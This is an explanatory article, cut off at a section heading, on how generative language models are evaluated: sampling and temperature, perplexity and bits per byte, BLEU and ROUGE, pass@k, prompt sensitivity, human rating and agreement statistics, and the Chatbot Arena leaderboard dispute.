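# Testing what generative language models can do, and why the testing has to continue

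## What it means to test a language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces words that could plausibly follow. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to draft letters, write software, ask about medicine and law and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Testing a model, which the field calls evaluation, means finding out what it can do. Companies test models before buying them, developers and governments test them to judge whether they are dangerous, and researchers compare successive models to see how fast the technology is improving.

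Programmers write ordinary software to do a particular thing, so people rarely have to ask what it can do. Developers train a language model to predict the next word of an enormous quantity of text, and abilities in translation, arithmetic or programming come out of that training without anyone writing them in. An explainer by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that researchers cannot easily tell beforehand which tasks a model will manage. They have to find out by testing it.

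### How a model produces text

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it has a fixed vocabulary of them. Two philosophers, Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the core of the model as a single mathematical function. It takes a list of tokens and returns a number, a score, for every token in the vocabulary. Everything else happens outside that function. A formula with the name softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

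$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. The software then samples one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation.

Suppose somebody asks a model to summarize a two-page report that recommends closing a town's swimming pool. The model has written "The report advises the council to", and the candidates for the next token are "close", "repair" and "sell", with (invented) scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the summary goes wrong about one time in three. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "close" rises to 87% and the error rate falls to 13%, though the model itself is unchanged. Since each token becomes part of the input for the next one, a run that draws "repair" may well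 continue with a fluent account of what the repairs would cost.

### Why that makes testing hard

Testing a language model takes more than comparing one output with the right answer, as an engineer might with a calculator, because the same prompt can produce a different output next time. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) list this randomness among the ways generative AI differs from products that other fields have learned to test. They also cite its open-endedness, since developers often leave the uses of a generative system open on purpose, whereas the unplanned uses of medicines and personal computers are departures from an intended one. That leaves no specification to check the system against. They argue that one result is a habit of measuring vague targets such as "general intelligence".

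Tasks also differ in what counts as a right answer. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes closed-ended tasks, in which the model picks from a list of options, from open-ended ones, in which it has to produce something new. Summarising the pool report is open-ended. One good summary might begin with the recommendation and another with the cost of heating the water, and the two might not share a sentence. Harding and Sharadin think there are some capabilities that no test fixed in advance can measure. One of their examples is writing beautiful poetry, because people disagree about beauty. Another is organising one particular person's calendar, which is too specific for anyone to have built a test for it.

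### Capability, usual behaviour and safety

A capability is what a model can do when it is well prompted and equipped, which may be much more than it usually does. Harding and Sharadin define this more exactly. They say a model is able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions (a prompt, a sampling setting, perhaps tools), it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". A model "tries" to add if adding is the best explanation of its output, so the definition does not imply that the model has a will or an inner life.

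The condition is meant to exclude accidental successes. A model told to output 57 whatever the question is will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding anything. Harding and Sharadin check for this by varying the input. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 but stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the sign. On the pool report, a tester could reverse the recommendation, which should reverse the summary, and then alter the letterhead, which should not affect the summary's substance. Harding and Sharadin concede that the check has limits, since every change to the input is relevant in a task like translation, and no test of outputs alone can distinguish two inner processes that always give the same output.

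Usual behaviour is a matter of tendencies, or propensities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, show with a little mathematics why it needs separate treatment. A standard model from educational testing gives the probability of success on a task as

$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\theta$ is the ability of whoever takes the test, $b$ the difficulty of the task and $a$ the sharpness of the transition from failure to success. More ability never hurts. A tendency such as caution is different, since both too little and too much of it can spoil the result, so they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

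$$P \propto \sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Success is now likely only while the tendency $\theta$ lies between the limits $b_l$ and $b_u$. One illustration is a system that prefers red and must choose whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it choose wrongly; if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference will. Neither mistake comes from an inability to compare numbers. In experiments on six families of models, capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone. The experimenters deliberately pushed the models' tendencies in one direction or the other, and designed multiple-choice questions easy enough that ability would not be the obstacle. The experiments therefore establish that tendencies can cause failures, but not how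 many failures they cause in everyday use.

A high capability score does not show whether a model is safe or unsafe, because safety also depends on what the model tends to do, the safeguards around it and who is using it. A model that can find security holes is useful to both a network's owner and an attacker. A much weaker model can still do harm by confidently giving bad medical advice. Testers therefore use separate methods for safety, such as red teaming, in which people attack a model's safeguards to find where they fail. The best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026), which Singapore's AI safety institute hosts, leaves red teaming out of its scope.

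### The parts of a test

To find out whether a model can summarise two-page reports, a tester might collect 200 of them and choose a way to score the summaries. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The metric is the rule that turns the outputs into a number. It could be the share of summaries that state the recommendation correctly, or the number of words a summary has in common with one written by a person (the reference text). Carro and colleagues warn against confusing the metric with the criterion it is meant to measure. If the criterion is faithfulness to the report, counting shared words is a risky substitute, because "should close the pool" and "should not close the pool" differ by one word.

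A harness is the software around the model that can give it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A simple harness gives the model the two pages and collects one reply. A richer one might let the model look up the council's accounts, keep notes and revise its draft. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full capability, through better prompts, tools, further training or more computation. For example, "Summarise this" is a minimal prompt, and a better one tells the model who will read the summary and includes three good summaries as examples. A better harness or prompt can change the score without any change to the model.

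A test is reliable to the degree that it gives the same result when repeated. If a model gets the recommendation right 67% of the time, chance will move its score on 200 reports by up to six or seven points either way in most runs, so a rival that scores 71% may not be better. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

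Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures, and repeating a test does not make it more valid. If the 200 documents were newspaper stories, which put the main point first, a model could do well on every run by copying the opening lines and still be useless on a council report that has its conclusion on the second page. Validity is hard to establish because a capability is what social scientists call a construct, something that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that researchers can instead compare tests with one another. Scores on several tests of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and their pattern should differ from that of scores on tests of other things (discriminant validity).

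Bean and colleagues examined how benchmarks move from a phenomenon to a task, a metric and finally a claim, and found weaknesses at every step. Of the articles they reviewed, 78.2% defined the phenomenon being measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. About a fifth required a particular output format, which a model can fail to produce even when it has solved the problem.

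*Constructing Capabilities* (Grill, 2024) takes a harsher view. It argues that capabilities are partly constructed, and that the companies that profit from a model also largely control how the public sees it tested. Grill's example is Google's December 2023 announcement of Gemini Ultra, which gave the model 90% for a capability labelled "general". The figure came from a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The label goes far beyond what such an exam can show, whether or not one accepts all of Grill's theory.

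### Passing and failing

If having a capability means only that a model reliably succeeds under some set of conditions, then finding one such set is enough to show that the model has the capability. A failure rules out only the conditions the tester used, and the model may still succeed under others.

Psychologists have long known that people can fail a test of an ability they have. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of whether she understands that others can hold false beliefs because she misunderstood the wording of the question. Similarly, a language model may be unable to reply in the format a test requires, even though it assigns the correct answer a higher probability than the other options. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) adds other causes of failure, such as an unlucky random sample or a fault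 in the program that extracts the answer from the reply. The paper therefore treats failures as a weakness only when they recur across similar items.

A pass needs checking as well. The model may have met the answers in its training data or found a shortcut. Harding and Sharadin recall the case of BERT, an early language model from Google, which scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from crude rules of thumb, such as answering yes when the sentences shared enough words, and its performance dropped once researchers wrote examples on which those rules gave the wrong answer. A tester can look for luck, memory and shortcuts by repeating the test with new and altered items, but has no comparable way to try every prompt and tool that might have turned a failure into a success. A failure at the first attempt is therefore poor evidence that a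 model can't do a task, though failure becomes more informative as the effort behind it grows. If a skilled team has spent a month on it and the model still cannot summarise the pool report, it probably can't do it.

Published research often draws conclusions about AI in general from tests of particular models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts they audited stated conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, in which the model works through intermediate steps before it answers, only 21.2% of the full texts disclosed whether the mode was on. In their example of how the error spreads, a clinical study tests a small, cheap model with no tools and no reasoning, and a newspaper reports that AI fails at diagnosis. They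 argue that a claim about capability that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about only one test configuration. They did not rerun any of the studies, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change under other configurations.

### Towards a science of testing

Weidinger and colleagues argue that all this falls short of a science. A science would need theories that experiments can contradict and instruments that give consistent results that also hold outside the laboratory, and researchers would have to keep refining both. One precedent they give is the thermometer. Early thermometers gave different readings, so their makers looked for a dependable liquid, and the effort to calibrate them changed what people understood temperature to be. Car safety developed in a similar way. The industry first blamed drivers, then considered how well a car protects its occupants in a crash, and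 in Europe later considered pedestrians and cyclists too.

For the pool report, a theory would explain what makes a document hard to summarise (perhaps conflicting figures, or a conclusion that the writer never quite states) and predict which unseen reports a model will get wrong. A score of 67% provides neither the explanation nor the prediction. NIST, the US standards agency, is also doubtful about present practice. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

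The thermometer is an encouraging precedent, but instrument makers had decades to improve it while the boiling of water stayed the same. Developers replace their language models every few months, and a benchmark can stop being useful almost as quickly, once the best models score near its maximum or its questions leak into their training data. Any test of a language model, whether it is a word count or a trial with human volunteers, therefore has to be judged on both what it can show and how long its result stays true.

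## Scoring text against known answers

The easiest way to test a language model is to have a program compare its predictions or output with a text known to be right. A tester can run the comparison on a hundred models, or repeat it next year, and the same output will get the same score. CSET notes that benchmarks need little human involvement to run, though they may take many hours to develop, and that developers usually lead with benchmark results when they release a model. But the more ways there are to do a task well, the less useful it is to compare the output with only one of them.

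### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text that somebody else wrote. The tester gives the model the beginning of the text, records the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, then moves on by one token and does the same again. The formula is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $t_i$ is the token in position $i$. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5. The logarithms add up to −4.85 and average −1.21, so the perplexity is $e^{1.21}$, or about 3.36. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 3.36 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1.

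Researchers often report the logarithm (1.21 here), which they call log-perplexity, cross-entropy or the loss. Developers try to reduce this quantity in pretraining, the initial training on next-word prediction, so getting it takes them almost no extra work.

Two models' perplexities are comparable only if they come from the same text, because a standard contract is easier to predict than a poem. The models must also split the text into the same tokens. The four probabilities above multiply to 1/128. Another model might split the same text into seven shorter tokens and give each a probability of 0.5, and those probabilities also multiply to 1/128. Both models predicted the text equally well, but the second has a perplexity of 2 and the first has one of about 3.4.

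The usual remedy is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store it. Both models need 7 bits to encode the text, since $\log_2 128 = 7$, and if it is 20 bytes long they both score 0.35 bits per byte. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends bits per byte as a measure that does not depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that this is not quite true. They consider untrained models, which spread their probability evenly over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. If the text has $N$ tokens and $B$ bytes, such a model scores

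$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N}{B}\,\log_2 V$$

A larger vocabulary splits text into fewer tokens but makes each one harder to guess, and the two effects do not cancel out. Models that have learned nothing should all get the same score in bits per byte, but their scores vary with vocabulary size. The score was lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens on English web text, about 117,000 on Russian and only 504 on Hindi. A difference in bits per byte between two trained models may therefore come partly from their tokenizers.

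Researchers disagree about how closely perplexity follows capability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data to the same perplexity have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, design or tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents with different tokenizers, and found only weak links between bits per byte and test scores. The strongest correlation, on the school maths problems in GSM8K, was −0.30, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the 85 models were so alike that their scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as they would between repeated runs. That left little real difference to measure.

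A strong overall correlation can still have important exceptions. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) studied models compressed by storing their internal numbers less precisely. Across nine heavily compressed builds, larger rises in perplexity went with greater losses in the ability to define rare words, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Yet two of the models had nearly identical perplexity curves and opposite results on the definitions.

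### Predicting well and writing well

A model that predicts human writing well can still write badly. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had OpenAI's GPT-2 continue a story about unicorns in the Andes. When they searched for the most probable continuation, they got the name of a Mexican university over and over. Each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable, so the search got stuck in a loop. People often use words that a model rates as improbable. Holtzman and colleagues therefore argued that good generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, rather than the lowest a search can find.

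GPT-2 is obsolete, but grading generated text by its perplexity can still favor repetition. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a passage that mostly repeats "carrots are carrot" had a better (lower) perplexity, 4.29, than the well-formed question "What is the sound of the carrot?", which got 50.31. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) compares two models that fill in many tokens at once. One had the better perplexity in all eight comparisons, by a factor of 1.5 to 4.7, but a judge model (a language model used as a grader) rated the other's writing higher in seven and equal in the eighth. The model with the better perplexity often repeated chunks of sensible sentences.

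There is also a mathematical reason for caution, which Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work out: perplexity mixes accuracy with confidence. Suppose a model must choose between two answers, always puts probability $q$ on its choice, and is right in a share $a$ of cases. Its log-perplexity is

$$-a\ln q-(1-a)\ln(1-q)$$

A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.8 has an average log loss of 0.50. One that is right 85% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a worse loss, 0.70, because log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Anyone choosing by perplexity, which rises with log loss, would pick the less accurate model.

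Averaging over many tokens causes the opposite problem, because it can nearly hide a mistake. Veličković and colleagues prove that if a model of a common type can copy some infinitely long string of digits with full confidence, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly with a log-perplexity arbitrarily close to zero. They tested this on Google's Gemma 3 4B with a row of zeros that ended in a single 1. As the row got longer, the chance that the model would copy the final 1 fell sharply, and the perplexity moved closer to that of a row of zeros alone. Similarly, one wrong figure in a long financial document could matter a great deal but hardly change the average.

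### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI nevertheless wants the industry to use perplexity to measure how fast AI is advancing. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this on 22 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the company's figures since GPT-3.5, which show competitors more clearly where it stands. The test data come from internal code that OpenAI held out of training. The perplexities in the table assume that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

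| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | below 2.2 | "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 2.1 | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 2.0 | further capabilities, which OpenAI cannot yet name |

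Pachocki favors perplexity because other tests quickly stop being useful. The benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 period were largely useless by the time of GPT-4, whereas perplexity has kept falling and researchers still track it. He also expects AI systems to contribute more to pretraining research, and thinks a rapid series of advances there is conceivable as soon as 2027. He therefore proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people can monitor AI systems better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he did not specify a first limit or a date.

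OpenAI lists several weaknesses of perplexity as a metric. It does not correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach, because code and prose are never fully predictable. Step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do, does not lower its perplexity.

That last weakness is serious for a measure of pace. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph, although they are almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. A limit based on perplexity alone would have counted almost none of that progress. He also mentions a worry that OpenAI changed its tokenizer after GPT-4, which could have distorted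 the curve.

Comparisons between companies are harder still, since each has its own tokenizer and test data. Microsoft could make one because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use the test set. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, which Mustafa Suleyman, who announced the result, described as roughly comparable to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He suggested that other companies might have to report bits per byte, which would introduce the problem that Schaeffer and Koyejo describe. OpenAI's curve is valuable evidence about that company's pretraining. An industry-wide limit based on it would need at least a shared test set and a second measure for everything that happens after pretraining.

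### Overlap with a reference text

When a model writes a text of its own, a program can count how much of its wording also occurs in a human-written reference text. Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced the best-known rule for this, BLEU, in 2002 to score machine translations. BLEU takes every single word in the model's text, then every run of two, three and four words, and calculates what share of each also appears in the reference. A word counts only as often as the reference contains it; otherwise a translation consisting of "the the the" could get full marks for its single words. The four shares go into the formula

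$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\,e^{1-r/c}\right)\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share for runs of $n$ words, $c$ is the length of the model's text, and $r$ is the length of the reference. The first factor penalises texts that are too short.

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 to score summaries, where leaving something out is a common fault. Its basic form calculates the share of the reference's words, or word pairs, that appear in the model's summary. Another version is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

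Suppose the reference is "the meeting was postponed until Friday", and two models produce the sentences below.

| Model's sentence | Words shared | Word pairs shared | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "they moved the meeting to Friday" (correct) | 3 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 0 |
| "the meeting was postponed until Monday" (false) | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 0.76 |

The correct sentence gets a BLEU score of zero because it has no run of three words in common with the reference, though many programs add a small correction to avoid zeros. All the sentences have six words, so ROUGE produces the same shares and the same wrong ranking. Replacing "Friday" with "Monday" removes one matching word, just as a harmless synonym would.

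BLEU's inventors designed it to be averaged over many sentences, not to score single ones, so that unlucky wordings would tend to cancel out. In their own trial, it ranked five translators (three programs and two people) in the same order as human judges did. Ehud Reiter's *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018) collected 284 correlations with human judgements from 34 papers and concluded that the evidence supported BLEU as a diagnostic tool for translation systems, but not as a way to judge individual texts or anything other than translation. In 2022 the organisers of an annual comparison of translation metrics put "Stop Using BLEU" in the title of their results, after overlap metrics had again agreed poorly with expert ratings.

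Neural metrics trained to predict human ratings did better in that comparison and have largely replaced older metrics in translation research. For open-ended writing, many testers now use judge models. BLEU and ROUGE are now used mainly as quick checks. A developer can use them to see that a system's output has changed, but not whether it has improved.

### Answers that a program can check

Testers can avoid the problem of wording by asking only questions whose answers a program can mark right or wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a corresponding change in metric, from perplexity during pretraining to success rates once the model is solving problems.

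To score a multiple-choice test, a program only has to compare the model's choices with the answer key. MMLU, the 57-subject exam behind Google's claim for Gemini Ultra, is scored this way, as is GPQA, whose science questions non-experts answer poorly even after half an hour of searching the internet. A model that guesses among four options will be right about a quarter of the time, so a score of 40% means much less than it seems to. The options also help the model by including the correct answer, whereas a doctor seeing a patient has to think of the possible diagnoses.

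With exact match, the model gets no options to choose from. It produces an answer, typically a number or a name, and the program checks whether that answer is identical to the stored one. This suits a question like "To which day did they postpone the meeting?", where the stored answer is "Friday" and "Monday" is wrong. But the program would also reject "on Friday", or "1,000" when the stored answer is "1000", so the tester has to write rules for ignoring differences that don't matter. Exact match also doesn't check how the model reached its answer, and faulty reasoning can produce the right number.

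Program tests accept much more varied answers. The model writes a program, and the tester runs it on a set of inputs to check whether it gives the expected results. Two programs can both pass with hardly a line in common. HumanEval, which Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2021, consists of 164 short programming problems scored this way. Chen and colleagues also scored the model's solutions with BLEU and found that the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped. Program tests miss errors that their writers' cases don't cover, and faulty tests in the later benchmark SWE-bench have rejected correct solutions.

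Because outputs vary between attempts, programmers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If the tester generates $n$ solutions and $c$ of them pass, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ solutions drawn at random from the $n$ are all failures. If three of ten solutions pass, pass@1 is 0.30. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten solutions and 21 ways to choose five of the seven failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The tester does this for each problem and averages the results. At a temperature near zero, the ten solutions will be almost the same, so extra attempts will add little.

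The relevant $k$ depends on who is using the model and whether they can recognise a success. For someone who asks for a program and runs whatever comes back, it is pass@1. A larger $k$ is relevant when there is a quick and reliable check, such as a good set of program tests, because software can then generate many attempts and keep one that works. It also matters for misuse, because an attacker who can try many times may need to succeed only once. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the model solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

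A high pass@k can mislead when there is no way to check which answers are correct. On multiple-choice questions with four options, five independent random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time. A user who needs the model to succeed every time also faces much worse odds than pass@1. In the example with three passes out of ten, pass@1 is 30%, but the chance that two solutions drawn at random both work is under 7%.

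### How the question changes the score

Even with a perfect answer key, testers can get different scores from the same model on the same questions. In one of Schaeffer and Koyejo's examples, the question is which piece of safety equipment keeps mould spores out of the respiratory system. The tester can list safety goggles, a breathing mask, rubber gloves and a lead apron as options A to D and see which letter the model gives the highest probability. Or the tester can omit the list and compare the probabilities of the four phrases. The first method requires the model to connect letters with options. The second favours short phrases, because each further token lowers the probability. Some testers, but not all, correct for this by dividing by length.

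Such rules affect even an untrained model's score. Schaeffer and Koyejo's untrained models scored 22.95% on MMLU when they had to pick a letter, instead of the expected 25%. This was because all four letters were equally probable, the software broke ties by choosing the first, and the first option is correct in 22.95% of the questions.

Much of what a model has to predict can concern the form of an answer rather than which answer is right. An untrained model needed about 135 bits on average to encode the text of MMLU's correct answers. About 95 of those bits went to predicting that the answer would be one of the listed options, and only 40 went to choosing the right one. A multiple-choice score depends only on that choice. In trained models, too, most of the difference in bits per byte between tokenizers lay in the part that does not affect multiple-choice scores, which helps explain why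 bits per byte and multiple-choice scores disagree.

Trained models have proved very sensitive to how questions are presented. In a 2023 study, Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between parts of a question. In the most extreme case they found, this changed the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B by 76 percentage points. In 2024, Norah Alzahrani and colleagues found that reordering the options in multiple-choice tests, or changing how the answer was read off, could move models by up to eight places in a ranking.

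Wording can matter as much as layout. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems, and the accuracy of an OpenAI model on one set rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. The model could do far more arithmetic than its score on the plain questions suggested. Developers have since trained reasoning models to work through the steps without being asked, so the added sentence is now much less useful. Current models may well be less sensitive to stray spaces too, but testers cannot assume this of a new model. CSET adds that developers have a reason to look for the prompt that gives their own model the best score, which makes published scores harder to compare. Testing models with several prompt formats and publishing the full range of scores would show how much of one model's lead over another depends on the prompt.

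The need for an answer key also influences what researchers measure. School mathematics, exam questions and short programs have keys, so many tests cover them and a model's progress in those subjects is easy to follow. A summary of the pool report has no key. A program can check whether it mentions the closure, but someone has to read it to judge whether it represents the report fairly and is clear to a councillor in a hurry.

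## Ratings by people and by other models

When a task has no answer key, testers may ask members of the public, professionals in the field or, to save time and money, another language model to judge the output. A reader can recognise a good summary of the pool report even if nobody anticipated its wording. But readers disagree, miss errors and sometimes prefer a more polished text to a more accurate one, so testers have to check the judges as well as the models.

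### How people rate text

A person using a rating scale reads one summary and gives it marks, perhaps 1 to 5 for accuracy and 1 to 5 for clarity. The marks indicate how good a text is, not only whether it is better than another. But people use scales differently. One rater may give a 3 where another gives a 4, and the same rater may get stricter over an afternoon.

In pairwise choice, the rater sees two summaries of the same report and picks the better one or calls it a tie, so a strict rater and a lenient one can reach the same verdict. The choice doesn't show whether either summary is good enough, though, and the better one may still be too poor to give to a councillor. The work also grows quickly as systems are added, from 28 pairs for eight systems to 190 for twenty.

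In either design, testers usually blind the raters by removing names and shuffling the order, since people may judge a text differently if they know that a machine or a famous company produced it. They also give some texts to two raters and measure how often the verdicts match. The raw share can flatter the raters. If two people each approve 90 of 100 summaries at random, they will still agree on about 82 of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

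$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two raters agree on 85 summaries, kappa is 0.03/0.18, or 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Raters may disagree because they were careless or because the tester asked a vague question. In 2020 David Howcroft and colleagues reviewed 165 papers from two decades of research on text generation in which people had rated the output. The papers used more than 200 names for what the raters were judging, which the reviewers reduced to 71 distinct qualities. Two papers might both report "fluency" after asking their raters about different things. In 2025 Anya Belz, Simon Mille and Craig Thomson published a standard set of names and definitions because researchers still could not assume that two studies of "fluency" had measured the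 same quality.

### Public votes

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one or for a tie. Because visitors write their own prompts, new questions keep coming in, including some that no test designer would have thought of.

Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is also popular in sport. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

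$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the votes between them, and one rated 400 points above should win 91%. Only the differences matter, so adding 500 points to every rating would change nothing. Software looks for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. This is fairer than comparing win rates, because a model gets less credit for beating weak opponents.

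The formula also allows Arena to rank models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should win 76% of its votes against C. This works only if a single scale can describe all the voters' preferences, which may not be true if the mix of voters, such as programmers and poets, changes from month to month. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, add that a chain of comparisons has to connect all the models, and that retiring models can break it. They found that Arena had almost entirely withdrawn 205 of its 243 public models from voting, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

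A vote records which answer a visitor preferred, and most visitors will not check whether that answer was true. In 2023 Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo found that people noticed fewer factual errors in text with an assertive tone. Developers can also learn what visitors like, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may become fitted to the formats and subjects popular on the site. Arena now offers ratings that adjust for length and formatting, which reduces the reward for long answers with many headings but does not show voters which answer was correct.

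### The dispute over private testing

Singh and colleagues examined two million votes from January 2024 to April 2025 and argued that Arena's procedures favoured a few large companies. Developers could enter several versions of a model under false names, see how each scored, and release the best. The researchers found 27 private versions from Meta in early 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories.

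Publishing only the best of several scores exaggerates how good a model is, even if all the versions are identical, because the highest score is likely to be partly luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same model twice. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

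Arena replied that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping error margins, so the gap was statistical noise. It also denied having a secret policy. It had published its testing rules in March 2024, any developer could enter as many versions as capacity allowed, and it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Cohere employs several of the paper's authors and competes in the ranking. Arena also has an interest in the outcome, since its standing depends on people trusting its scores.

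The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. The paper gives inconsistent figures for its simulation. In one place it reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that the result depended on how much the researchers had assumed the versions would vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrived.

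A rough calculation supports Arena on the part of the gain that comes from luck. The identical copies had error margins of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 identical versions would then score some 20 points too high on average, enough to turn an even contest into a predicted win rate of 53%. Fresh votes after release would remove that advantage. They would not remove the advantage of a version that voters do prefer, and developers do not usually test 27 identical versions. Arena thinks it is good that testing helps companies find their best model. It is good if voters prefer more capable models, but less so if the winning version is only more charming. The ranked version may also differ from the released one. In April 2025 Meta advertised the Arena score of an experimental Llama 4 model, tuned for conversation, that was not the one it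 gave the public.

A similar argument concerned data. Companies whose models appear more often collect more of the visitors' prompts, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the total. When they increased the share of Arena data in a small model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a judge model instead of voters. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can train a model for the kind of question asked on Arena, but it doesn't show how many votes this would gain.

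Arena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in after release, if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. It did not accept the paper's main recommendation, to publish every score. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the incentive to enter dozens of models and reveal only the best one. If every score were published, outsiders could also see how many attempts a company needed.

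### Professionals as judges

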